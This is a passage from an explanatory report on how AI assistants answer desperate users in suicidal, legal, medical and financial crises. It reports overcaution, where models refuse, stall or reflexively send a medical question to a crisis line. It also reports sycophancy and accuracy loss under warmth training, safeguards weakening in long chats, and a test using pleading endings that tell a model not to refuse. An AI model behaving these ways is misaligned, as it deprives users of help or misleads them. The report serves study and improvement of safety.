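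Whether a model can have duties of its own depends on whether it can act for reasons, which is unsettled. Goodin's principle applies to the company's choices either way, because people there decide the training, the system prompt, the filters and the retirement date, and they can foresee that some users will have nowhere else to go. Quill and Cassel's account applies less strongly to a company, because it grows out of a personal relationship that a firm with hundreds of millions of users can't have. A company can still meet a reduced version of that obligation by not going silent in a crisis, being clear about what the assistant can't do, giving notice before a change and never letting the assistant promise to stay.

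### The case for caution

An assistant may have a duty to protect someone, but if it is unreliable, it may fulfil that duty best by finding them better help. The evidence on chatbots' reliability is mixed. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies, concludes that general-purpose chatbots systematically misjudge intermediate levels of suicide risk. It also cites a test in which 48% of commercial chatbot apps never directed suicidal users to emergency services. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* reviews 27 studies of chatbots in mental health care, 21 of which reported inadequate detection of crises. It cites only one study for the opposite danger, that safety features end therapeutic conversations at critical moments. Researchers have looked much harder for missed crises than for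 abandonment, so these counts don't show how common each one is.

Much of this work predates current models. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models are getting better at obvious crises, but may still go along with a harmful request, such as one to plan a diet of 500 calories a day. McBain dislikes hard stops, but told the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel comfortable with chatbots handling people who need an emergency response until clinical trials show that chatbots can do it well.

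People making last-hope appeals also have the least protection against a bad answer. A patient with a doctor's appointment in the morning can mention what the chatbot suggested and learn that it was wrong, but someone without a doctor has no such check. The lack of alternatives makes both refusals and errors more harmful, so a user's vulnerability alone isn't enough reason to choose answering over referring, or the reverse.

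Caution is a reason for the assistant to choose carefully which parts of a question it answers. It is a reason to give a referral and nothing else only if people follow the referral up, and Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of those shown a crisis line while searching online about suicide call it.

### A worked comparison

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people make last-hope appeals and 400 of them have human help within reach. If the assistant gives only a referral, 40 people reach that help and the other 960 get nothing. If it gives an answer plus a prepared referral, with the right office, its opening hours and what to say there, 80 people reach human help. The other 920 rely on the answer, which helps 736 of them and misleads 184 (20%).

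The fuller reply therefore helps 816 people, 776 more than the referral alone, but misleads 184. If everyone who gets help counts equally, the referral alone is better only if misleading one person does more than 776/184, or about 4.2, times as much harm as helping one person does good. Changing one assumption at a time moves this break-even point.

| Assumption | Break-even cost of misleading one person |
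|---|---|
| Original example | 4.2 |
| The answer misleads 5% of those who rely on it | 19.9 |
| The answer misleads 40% of those who rely on it | 1.6 |
| The referral alone gets 200 people to human help | 3.3 |
| Half of the 736 would have managed just as well without the answer | 2.2 |
| The referral alone discourages 50 people so badly that it harms them as much as a misleading answer | 5.8 |
| 100 of the 736 slide into harmful reliance, which harms them as much as a misleading answer | 2.4 |

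The error rate matters most. If the answer misleads a share *e* of the 920 people who rely on it, the break-even point is (960 − 920*e*)/(920*e*), which rises steeply as *e* gets small. The number of people who follow a bare referral matters less. Even if all 400 people who have somewhere to go followed it, the break-even point would fall only to 2.3, because the other 600 have nowhere to go.

The example treats reaching a human as worth no more than getting a sound answer. If it is worth more, the fuller reply usually does better, since it leads twice as many people to a human. That advantage could disappear if the answer makes people feel they have already dealt with the problem, as the agreeable AI did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. If human help is worth five times as much as a sound answer, and only 20 people now go on to get it, the break-even point is 3.5.

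The table includes both harmful reliance and abandonment, and with these numbers neither reverses the result unless misleading someone does only a few times as much harm as helping them does good. A drug dose differs from a letter to a landlord in this respect because a wrong dose can kill, the patient may have no way of noticing the mistake, and nobody can take back a swallowed pill. If a wrong dose does 50 times as much harm as a right one does good, the fuller reply is better only if it misleads fewer than about 2% of the people who rely on it.

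A clumsy letter asking a landlord to repair the heating might set the tenant back a week and mean writing a second letter. The tenant can also read it before sending it. If a bad letter does twice as much harm as a good one does good, the assistant could mislead up to about 35% of users and still do better than a bare referral. The answer due in court on Thursday is more like the drug dose, because the tenant could lose their home over a missed deadline or a careless admission.

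The assistant can also answer some parts of a message and decline others. If a patient asks about a dose, it can decline to work out the number and still help them read the label, find a pharmacist or poison line that is open now, and recognise the symptoms that call for an ambulance. The patient then gets most of the benefit without relying on the assistant for the figure that could do the most damage.

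## Finding out whether other help exists and how urgent the problem is

An assistant can't tell which parts of a message to answer until it understands the user's situation, and users who say it is their last hope seldom explain that situation. When the tenant writes "if you can't write my answer I lose the flat", they may have rung every legal aid office in the county or only one. The assistant first has to find out which, and how long the tenant has.

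### Four situations behind the same words

Sometimes people really can't get help. *Getting in the Door* (2024), a study of how US legal aid offices screen applicants, describes people waiting on hold for hours to reach programmes that can afford to serve only some of those who qualify. Joining that queue may not help a tenant who has a hearing in two days.

In other cases help exists, but the person doesn't know about it or is afraid of it. Applicants struggle to judge whether they qualify for legal aid, because eligibility can depend on vague terms such as the "severity" of the need for a repair. The four programmes in the study's Missouri pilot also had very different requirements, so someone refused by one office may still qualify at another. Fear calls for a different reply, because the debtor may already know where the free advice office is but worry that it will send a letter to the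 house.

Hopelessness can make people dismiss options they already know about. The person awake at 3 a.m. has friends but has ruled them all out. If their reasons for doing so are about themselves ("they'd be relieved") rather than whether a friend is available ("she's on a night shift"), a list of phone numbers probably won't help much.

Users can also plead to pressure the model into doing something it should decline. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) tests for this by adding fixed endings to harmful requests, each based on praise, trust, dependency or disappointment. One ending starts with "You are the only assistant who really understands me", which any lonely user could write, but then includes an instruction not to refuse.

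| Situation | A reply from the user that points to it | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Help is out of reach | "I rang all three offices. The first appointment is after the hearing." | Do as much of the work as it safely can, and be clear about the rest |
| Help is unknown or feared | "The court has a help desk?" or "They'll write to my wife." | Name the specific help and deal with the specific fear |
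| Hopelessness hides the options | "What's the point? They'd be relieved." | Ask about safety, keep talking, and look for one person to contact |
| The plea is pressure | "Skip the warnings and help me backdate the receipt." | Decline that part and help with the rest |

These situations overlap, and a sincere, desperate tenant may well ask for a backdated receipt. The assistant doesn't have to work out who is lying, because it can treat the request as if it came from a calm stranger. If it would help a stranger draft an answer to the court, it should help this tenant too. The tenant's despair is no reason to help forge a receipt if the assistant would otherwise refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, lists needlessly assuming bad intent as a failure. Anthropic also wants Claude to look for the need behind a request. Here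 the tenant needs proof of payment, and a bank statement might provide it.

A user's plea doesn't earn them extra permission, but it can still be a reason for extra care, because a question about medication limits is routine from most people but alarming from someone who wants to die. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider the setting, being more forthcoming about such limits if the system prompt says it works with intensive-care teams and more cautious if the prompt says users may be emotionally vulnerable.

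### What to ask, and when to answer first

Five questions do most of the work of telling these situations apart, roughly in this order:

1. Is anyone in danger right now?
2. When is the deadline, or the point after which the damage is hard to undo?
3. What have you already tried?
4. What happened when you tried it?
5. Who is nearby, or could be with you today?

The question about danger comes first because its answer can make the others irrelevant for the moment. The deadline comes next because it determines which help is useful. An adviser who is free in ten days can't help with a hearing on Thursday. The fourth question is easy to leave out, but it matters because "legal aid turned me down" could mean that the tenant earns too much, that the office had no staff, or that the tenant hung up after two hours on hold. An office without staff may know of another office, and a tenant who hung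 up never got a decision.

The assistant shouldn't ask all five questions at once, and often shouldn't begin with a question. A reasonable rule is to ask first only if the answer would change the first thing the assistant says. The patient's new numbness is enough reason to get the leg examined today, and asking when the pain began would only delay them. (The section on medical problems covers how models misjudge medical urgency.) The tenant's deadline isn't until Thursday, so the assistant has time to ask one question about what the court papers demand. Under a default that Anthropic doesn't let operators switch off, Claude should give emergency contacts or basic safety information when there is a risk to life, even if it can't go into more detail.

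By default, models have tended not to ask questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 130 US adults discuss their own health questions with two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the conversations that participants shared, the ordinary version asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, while the version Google had tuned to seek context asked a specific clarifying question in 88%. Participants found the tuned version more helpful and better tailored to their situation, although they had no clear preference for which to use next time. In a smaller study by the same team, eight out of ten people preferred a prototype that asked questions for at least four turns before it answered.

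The placement of questions made a large difference. When they came at the end or in the middle of long answers, only one participant in ten answered them directly, and another took them for "rhetorical questions". The researchers then moved the running answer into a separate column, leaving only the questions in the chat. An assistant with only one column can get some of the same effect by keeping the reply short and ending on one question. Sayres and colleagues also cite work showing that people find two questions rolled into one harder to answer. They also cite a study in which simply instructing models to ask clarifying questions made them perform worse.

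The study excluded mental health questions, and participants were told not to act on what they learned, so it measured satisfaction and not whether anyone got better care. A frightened person may also have less patience than a paid volunteer. But the chatbots that Nepal and colleagues tested also rarely asked what was stopping the user from getting help. Without asking, an assistant can't tell whether the person has never heard of the help or is afraid of it.

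### Signals that build up over a conversation

People reveal their circumstances in no set order. The debtor might ask which card to stop paying, then whether his life insurance is up to date, then how to leave his passwords for his wife. Any one of these messages could come from someone putting his affairs in order after a scare, but together they are a reason to ask him directly whether he is thinking of ending his life. The assistant should be just as ready to take reassuring facts into account, such as his mentioning that he told his brother everything this morning.

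OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken as a conversation got longer. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, then give an unsafe answer many messages later. OpenAI's classifiers also sometimes underestimated how serious a message was.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT to connect such signals within a conversation, and had added "safety summaries" to carry them from one conversation to the next. These are short factual notes, written by a model trained for safety reasoning, about earlier events that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. If someone describes a suicide plan on Monday and asks a seemingly innocent question about medication on Wednesday,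 ChatGPT can use the note to interpret the second message in light of the first. It can then calm the situation, withhold the dangerous detail or point to safer options.

In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal in a later conversation without their knowing why.

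The summaries also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so they wouldn't help a tenant who mentioned eviction, debt and illness in three separate chats. OpenAI doesn't mention recording which help a person has already tried. Someone who had a bad experience with a crisis line on Monday could therefore get the same number on Wednesday, unless ChatGPT's ordinary memory holds that detail.

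### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose the classifier in the earlier example of 1,000,000 users, 1,500 of them at risk, now has 95% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 95% of the people at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning that it leaves 99% of everyone else unflagged.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
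| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags, about one in eight, are correct. The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of the people who are not at risk, but that group is so large that it accounts for most of the flags. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, where a very accurate test can still flag more healthy people than sick ones, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases.

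Whether it is good enough for one flag in eight to be correct depends on what happens after a flag. There are seven wrong flags for every right one, so an intervention does more good than harm only if it helps a person at risk more than seven times as much as it harms someone who isn't. A kind question about safety, asked while the assistant carries on helping, easily meets that standard, because it only briefly surprises someone who was wrongly flagged. Ending the conversation, locking the account or sending the police probably doesn't. At 900 million weekly users, the same rates would produce about 1.3 million correct flags and 9 million wrong ones every week, far more than any team could review. In August 2025 OpenAI was passing suspected threats to other people to human reviewers, who could refer imminent ones to the police, but it did not refer self-harm cases, citing privacy. The number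 of wrong flags is another reason not to refer them.

Asking a gentle question also helps the assistant identify which of the people it has flagged are at risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that it asks them all whether they are thinking about suicide, and that 80% of those at risk say yes, along with 4% of the others. Then 1,140 people at risk and about 400 who are not would say yes, so roughly three in four of those who say yes would be at risk. But 285 people at risk would say no, and the classifier missed another 75, so the assistant can't treat a "no" or the absence of a flag as proof that someone is safe. The next section covers how clinicians assess suicide risk.

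A flag's chance of being correct also depends on the group being screened. If 100 of every 1,000 people who make last-hope appeals are at risk, the same classifier would flag 95 of them correctly and only 9 of the others wrongly. In practice it would do worse, because despair over a debt can read much like despair about living. If it wrongly flagged 10% of those not at risk, about half its flags would be correct. A company therefore needs to measure its classifier on distressed users as well as on all users.

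### Whether distress makes models less accurate

Once the assistant has worked out what the person needs, it still has to give a correct answer, and some evidence suggests that models do this less reliably when the user is upset. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer without changing the content. They compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

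| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and a statement of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotional statement | 12.1 |

These figures are gaps between the warm model and the original, so they don't measure how an ordinary assistant responds to a user's sadness. The gap did not widen when users said how much was at stake. Warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so a company that tested only refusals would have missed the problem. To check whether the training process itself had caused the problem, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Those models did about as well as the originals, or better.

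Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth causes the drop in accuracy. They trained three small models on similar conversations with unaltered replies, and accuracy fell about as much as with warm replies, or more. One model's score on school mathematics fell from 39% to 25% after training on the unaltered replies but rose to 41% with the warm ones. They conclude that the mismatch between casual chat and factual tests caused much of the decline. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't explain why cold replies did so little harm in the earlier experiment. The two teams used models of different sizes, and rewriting the replies may have changed more than their tone. The safest reading for developers is that training for warmth can reduce accuracy and that good training data may prevent this.

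The same team wrapped 1,664 questions in sad, angry, happy or desperate wording and gave them to two of the small models, each in its original form and in two retrained versions. All six became more honest, meaning they were less likely to contradict their own beliefs under pressure, but medical reasoning got worse in five of them. The worst case was the original Llama model, whose accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent people with emotionally worded medical questions to crisis services instead of answering. A frightened patient asking about a numb leg could then be reflexively referred to a suicide hotline and left without medical help.

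Emotional wording seems to affect larger models' answers to factual questions less. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues put a sentence expressing one of six emotions, including fear and sadness, before questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects. The accuracy of three models, including Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2, usually changed only slightly, and stronger wording made little further difference. The effects varied more on questions about social situations.

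### Where models give way

In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used three successive messages to press eight recent models to accept a user's view. The models gave up easily checked facts in only 1.3% of conversations but endorsed the user's personal choice in 77%. Despair and other emotional framings won no more agreement than repeating the claim. In 303 conversations a model offered crisis resources, and in 53 of those it also endorsed the choice the user was pushing. So including a hotline number doesn't show that the rest of a reply is sound.

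Whether models accepted a user's wrong answer depended far more on how hard it was to check than on how the user pleaded. On logic puzzles, models adopted a wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue disproved it, and in 48% when it took 12 or 16 clues. Most of these were puzzles the model couldn't solve, so it had no answer of its own and followed the user's. When Yang and colleagues let two of the models reason for as long as they could, neither accepted a wrong answer to any of the reasoning problems. An assistant should therefore take the time to work out a court deadline or look up a rule before it accepts a desperate user's version. It should also check the claim that nobody else can help, which it can often do by searching for a help desk or a debt charity.

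Emotion does seem to affect how readily models criticise users. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on posts about personal conflicts, presented first as a stranger's story and then as the user's own. In the second case, the models withheld between 28% and 46% of the critical judgements they had made about the stranger. Telling them that the user had been lonely raised that share by a further 12.9 percentage points on average, while distress raised it by 10.3 and joy by 7.8. With posts about opinions, sad or distressed users mostly got replies that took no position, and fewer that openly agreed.

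This is consistent with the finding that despair adds nothing to the effect of repetition. Yang and colleagues measured whether models gave in to a user who kept pushing, and most models were already endorsing personal choices at a high rate. Li and colleagues measured what models left out when users hadn't pushed. The debtor is more likely to encounter this kind of omission. He may never ask whether hiding 19,000 of debt from his wife is a mistake, and a model that has detected his distress may only say how heavy a secret can feel.

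Li and colleagues suggest training models to keep an empathic tone separate from their judgement of what the user has done. Anthropic similarly wants Claude to avoid even white lies and to be honest when the truth is unwelcome. It also lets Claude keep its opinions to itself, which is sensible in politics but could excuse this kind of evasion. If the debtor's silence is likely to make his position worse, the assistant should say so gently and offer to help him plan the conversation.

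When a user is distressed, an AI should adjust the tone and order of its reply but be just as truthful. Suppose the tenant pastes in a draft answer on Wednesday night and writes, "Please tell me this is good enough, I can't take any more." The draft says the tenant owes two months of rent that they have already paid. A calm user with a month to spare could get a full review, starting with the layout. The tenant needs a short, kind message that starts with the mistaken admission, because they could lose the flat over it, and gives a corrected sentence.

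## Responding to despair and thoughts of suicide

Someone who tells an assistant at 3 a.m., "I just can't see a reason to be here tomorrow," could be thinking about suicide, or could be worn out and dreading the morning. They need a short, kind reply, but the assistant has to ask whether they are thinking about suicide before it can tell what to deal with first.

### What to do, in order

The AI should begin by acknowledging what the person wrote in a sentence or two. "That sounds like a very long night" is enough. A paragraph of sympathy delays asking about suicide, and "you have so much to live for" starts an argument the person has probably already had with themselves.

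The AI should then ask directly, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" Hints and euphemisms make it easy to say no. Asking does not appear to plant the idea. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies for *Psychological Medicine* in 2014, and none had found a significant rise in suicidal thoughts among the people researchers asked.

Asking is also the first step of question, persuade, refer (QPR), a method taught to people who aren't clinicians. A trained "gatekeeper" asks whether someone is thinking of hurting themselves and has a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to it. One expert whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted wondered whether chatbots could act as gatekeepers. The role suits an assistant because a gatekeeper doesn't provide treatment. But an assistant can't walk someone to a counsellor's door as a human gatekeeper can, so it has to make the referral through conversation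 alone.

If the answer is yes, the assistant needs to know how immediate the danger is. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians use to describe risk in common terms, has a useful order of questions. The first two in its short version are whether the person has wished to be dead and whether they have had thoughts of killing themselves. People who answer yes to the second are also asked whether they have thought about how, whether they have any intention of acting, and whether they have worked out a plan. Everyone is asked the last question, about past attempts and preparations. An assistant could ask one or two of these at a time and use the answers roughly as follows.

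| What the person reports | What the assistant does first |
|---|---|
| A wish not to wake up, but no thoughts of suicide | Talks about what lies behind it and asks who else knows |
| Thoughts of suicide without a method or intention | Agrees on a plan for tonight and a person to contact |
| Thoughts about how | Gets the means out of reach, then does the same |
| An intention, a plan or a recent attempt | Gets the means out of reach and a person or crisis line involved now |
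| Has acted, or is about to | Gives the emergency number at once and keeps talking |

Putting distance between a suicidal person and anything they could use to hurt themselves can delay an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move towards a crisis and back to stability within a single conversation, so the worst can pass during that delay. The person can lock the item away, give it to a housemate or leave the room. The assistant doesn't need to know what the item is, and shouldn't discuss how dangerous it is.

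Someone who can't imagine next month may still be able to agree on a plan for the hours until daylight that covers where to sit, how to pass the next twenty minutes, and what to do if things get worse. The plan should name another person to contact. The assistant should stay in the conversation while the user contacts them, because a message that gets no reply can feel like proof that nobody cares.

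### Safety plans and the evidence for them

Clinicians turn the same steps into a written safety plan. The version developed by the psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown lists coping steps and contacts in a set order: things patients can do alone, people and places that can distract them, people they can ask for help, and professionals. In a crisis, patients work down the list until something helps, or go straight to emergency help if they are in danger.

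Stanley, Brown and colleagues (*JAMA Psychiatry*, 2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. At five of them, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and followed up by phone. Over six months, 3.03% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% at the four departments that gave usual care. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so differences between the hospitals may explain part of the gap, and the study can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls.

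A smaller 2017 trial by Craig Bryan and colleagues randomly assigned 97 US soldiers to a similar crisis plan or a "contract for safety", in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. An estimated 5% of those with a plan attempted suicide within six months, against 19% of those with a contract, though these estimates rest on a handful of attempts. In 2021, Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies with 3,536 participants and found a 43% lower risk of suicidal behaviour with a plan, but no clear effect on suicidal thoughts. A plan seems to help people get through the thoughts without acting on them, a benefit an assistant would miss if it judged its success by whether the user felt better.

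In all this research, people wrote the plans with a trained human. A chatbot can use the same format, but it may not get the same results.

### Why nobody can predict an individual suicide

Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that three or four in every hundred high-risk people would die by suicide over the next couple of years. At 3.5 in a hundred, a group of 1,000 would lose 35 people in two years, or about one every three weeks. If the deaths were evenly spread, each member's chance of dying in a given week would be about one in 3,000. Even correctly identifying someone as high risk therefore gives little indication of whether they will die on a particular night.

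In a 2017 paper in *Psychological Bulletin*, Joseph Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies from fifty years and found that known risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Past attempts and self-harm are among the better predictors, but an assistant usually has no record of them. Risk ratings can also do harm, because someone rated low-risk may act soon afterwards on thoughts they never mentioned, and someone rated high-risk may go through an unwanted hospital stay after the danger has passed. In 2022 NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for England, told clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment.

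The Columbia questions are still worth asking because the answers determine what to do now. A person who has a plan and the means in the next room needs a different reply from one who wishes they could sleep for a year. But it would be a mistake to add up the answers and give worse help to anyone below some score.

### An annotated exchange

Suppose the person awake at 3 a.m. ends their message with "Please don't just give me a number. You're all I have." The assistant replies, "I'm glad you told me. It sounds as if you've been fighting this for hours. Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The question comes last, where the person is most likely to answer it. The reply neither disputes nor accepts "you're all I have." The assistant can mention the helpline later because the banner already shows one. Without a banner, the assistant should add the number on a short, separate line and continue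 the conversation.

The person writes, "Most nights. Tonight's worse." The assistant asks whether that means they have thought about how they would do it, or feel they might act. They have a method in mind, and what they would use is in the next room. The assistant replies, "Before anything else, could you lock that door, or go somewhere it isn't? Tell me when you've done it." Asking them to report back prompts them to follow the suggestion and lets the assistant know whether they have.

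When the person writes from the kitchen, "You're the only one who gets it," a good answer is, "I'm glad it helps to talk. I can't sit with you, though, and I won't know if it gets worse after you close this. You said you didn't want to wake anyone again. Who did you wake last time?" This is better than promising to always be there, as a warm model could easily do. The question follows up on the word "again" in the person's first message, which showed that someone had picked up before.

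It was the user's sister. She was kind about it, which is why they feel guilty. The assistant asks whether they would want her to wake them if she were in their position. This tests the belief that they are a burden without telling them they are wrong. Then it drafts a text that makes clear to her how serious it is: "I'm having a really bad night and I don't feel safe on my own. Can you ring me?"

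The person agrees to contact the crisis line if their sister hasn't rung in ten minutes, by text if they don't want to speak, and to call the emergency number if they feel they are about to act. The assistant keeps them company until the phone rings. If the person had refused to text their sister, the assistant should have asked what was stopping them and looked for someone else they could contact. If they had already hurt themselves, calling the emergency number would have come first.

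### Despair without thoughts of suicide

A widower writes, "There's nobody left who remembers our first flat. What's the point of any of it?" If the assistant answers with a crisis line, he may conclude that his grief is too alarming to mention, and he will still have nobody to talk to about the flat.

If a widower says "what's the point", the assistant should ask once whether he is thinking about suicide, because people who say this sometimes are. It should ask again if he says he wants to be with his wife. Many mourners say this without meaning to die, but some do. If he says no, the assistant should believe him enough to return to the subject he raised, perhaps by asking about the flat. It shouldn't hurry him towards acceptance or treat a few bad months as an illness. US psychiatrists can diagnose prolonged grief disorder in adults a year or more after a death, so if he still can't manage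 daily life by then, the assistant should suggest a grief therapist.

A man facing financial ruin needs more practical help. Legal trouble and other recent shocks raise the risk of suicide, so the AI should also ask him directly whether he is thinking about it. But if he isn't suicidal, talking only about his feelings does nothing about the four card bills he owes. Helping him work out which one to deal with tomorrow may ease his despair more than a breathing exercise would, and it gives him something to tell his wife.

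An assistant can fail someone who has lost their sense of purpose by agreeing that they have none. Saltz and Leibowicz describe how a skilled clinician accepts a patient's pain while gently questioning the conclusions they draw from it. Suppose a retired teacher writes that her school has closed and her thirty years of work came to nothing. The assistant can acknowledge the closure and ask about a pupil she remembers. Reasons for living, such as family, faith or plans, can protect people even when their risk factors haven't changed, but the teacher has to find her own. If the emptiness lasts for weeks and affects her sleep, appetite and friendships, she may be depressed, and the assistant should suggest that she see a doctor.

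### How the main assistants respond

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' published policies in February 2026 and collected some sample replies. The most basic reply was a one-sentence refusal with a link to the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Another offered sympathy, a list of helplines and advice to talk to someone the user trusted, but it didn't include a question.

ChatGPT went much further when a user wanted to hurt themselves but not to die. It declined to help them hurt themselves, asked whether they were safe, offered to find a helpline for their country and suggested moving anything dangerous out of reach. It also invited them to explain what was making the day so hard. Its coping ideas included a grounding exercise in which the user names five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. The reply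 covers most of the steps above, but it packs ten coping ideas into one message, which makes the question about safety easy to skip.

Some of these ideas resemble skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, which has some of the best evidence for reducing suicide attempts. But that therapy involves long-term work with a trained therapist. A single exercise may calm someone for a few minutes and help them through the next hour, but it doesn't replace a safety plan or support from another person.

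The table shows the February survey alongside later evidence, including the tests by Cantor and colleagues (March) and Nepal and colleagues (September) described in earlier sections.

| Assistant | Early 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Supportive replies, with a classifier that triggers a crisis banner | Anthropic has added a digital safety plan. In September, Opus 5.5 dropped its referral almost as soon as a user declined it |
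| ChatGPT | Empathy, grounding exercises and helplines | Since May, safety summaries can carry warning signs into later conversations |
| Gemini | Policy of redirecting high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing | In March, the website nearly always answered a suicidal user's plea for advice. In September, Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral after almost every refusal |
| Llama (Meta) | Safety tools that developers can switch on or leave off | In March, Meta's website nearly always answered the same plea |
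| Grok | Ban on promoting self-harm; reportedly inconsistent crisis resources | In March, the website refused the same plea every time |
| DeepSeek | No mention of self-harm in its terms of use | No comparable result in either test's findings described here |

Company policies don't reliably predict how chatbots respond to users. Google's policy describes a hard stop, but when Saltz and Leibowicz asked Gemini a question about self-harm in February, it replied with sympathy and several coping techniques. The survey also found no company that connected a suicidal user directly to a human.

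### The banner and safety plan in Claude

Under its published protocol, Anthropic trains Claude to respond with empathy, refer users to trained help and encourage them to contact people they trust. The protocol also includes a classifier that can trigger a banner, even when someone is writing fiction about suicide or asking how to help a friend.

The banner offers helplines chosen by the user's location. They come from ThroughLine, which Anthropic says keeps a checked list of services in more than 170 countries. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that users can dismiss the banner without consequences for their account, and that it then does not reappear for about two hours. If someone dismisses it at 3 a.m. and gets worse at 3.40, Claude itself has to raise the subject of help again.

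The banner may also link to a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. The plan takes about five minutes, guides the user one step at a time, needs no account and is available in nine languages. Anthropic recommends making the plan at a steadier moment and contacting a helpline or emergency services in a crisis. People can also fill it in while they wait for a helpline to answer.

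Neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the user's conversations with Claude. This protects people who fear exposure, but they have to explain themselves again, and Claude won't have the plan unless they share it. Claude can partly make up for this by helping the user think through each part of the plan, especially whom to list. Staff in the veterans' study phoned a few days later to ask whether the plan was working, but nobody makes those calls to these users.

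### What the law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems with human-like replies that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, suggests that this definition may include general assistants. Operators can't offer these chatbots without a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which must include a notice referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

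Operators must also publish details of the protocol and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation. From July 2027 they must report each year how many referral notices they issued. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

On paper, SB 243 requires more than a referral, but the referral notice is the only help it guarantees within the conversation. An operator doesn't have to ask whether the person is in danger or keep them talking, and the annual count of notices won't show whether anyone used the crisis line. Operators must also describe in their annual report any protocols that "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". The law doesn't order them to ban such replies, but a cautious lawyer might read it that way.

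According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve US states now have laws on companion chatbots, and all of these laws require operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. New York's law has applied since November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026), and some newer laws require more.

| Law | Applies from | What it adds to a referral |
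|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | July 2026 | Calming replies, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact when a life is at risk |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 2027 | "Additional intervention", based on clinical best practice, if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts |
| Washington HB 2225 | January 2027 | Detection of eating disorders, and measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm |
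| California SB 1119, for under-18s | July 2027 | Notice to a linked parent, or a direct connection to a crisis line, when the threat is credible and imminent |

Oregon's law comes closest to clinical practice, because it assumes that some people will still be in danger after seeing a crisis line number. But as Gluck points out, it doesn't define "additional intervention". A developer could comply by having the chatbot ask about safety and help plan for the night, or perhaps just by showing a second crisis line banner.

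California named SB 1119 "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. But the law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators choose between alerting a linked parent and offering the direct connection. If an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed as a result of conversations with the chatbot, it must tell a parent where practicable. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support. The law does not extend these protections to adults, and it leaves the SB 243 referral rule unchanged.

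China's measures go further by involving other people. An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly raised self-harm. The scholar Jeremy Daum objected that a stranger appearing in a seemingly private conversation could make the crisis worse (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The final rules, as summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), require providers to intervene and contact someone the user knows. This also applies when a user suffers a major loss of property, but work assistants and question-and-answer services are exempt.

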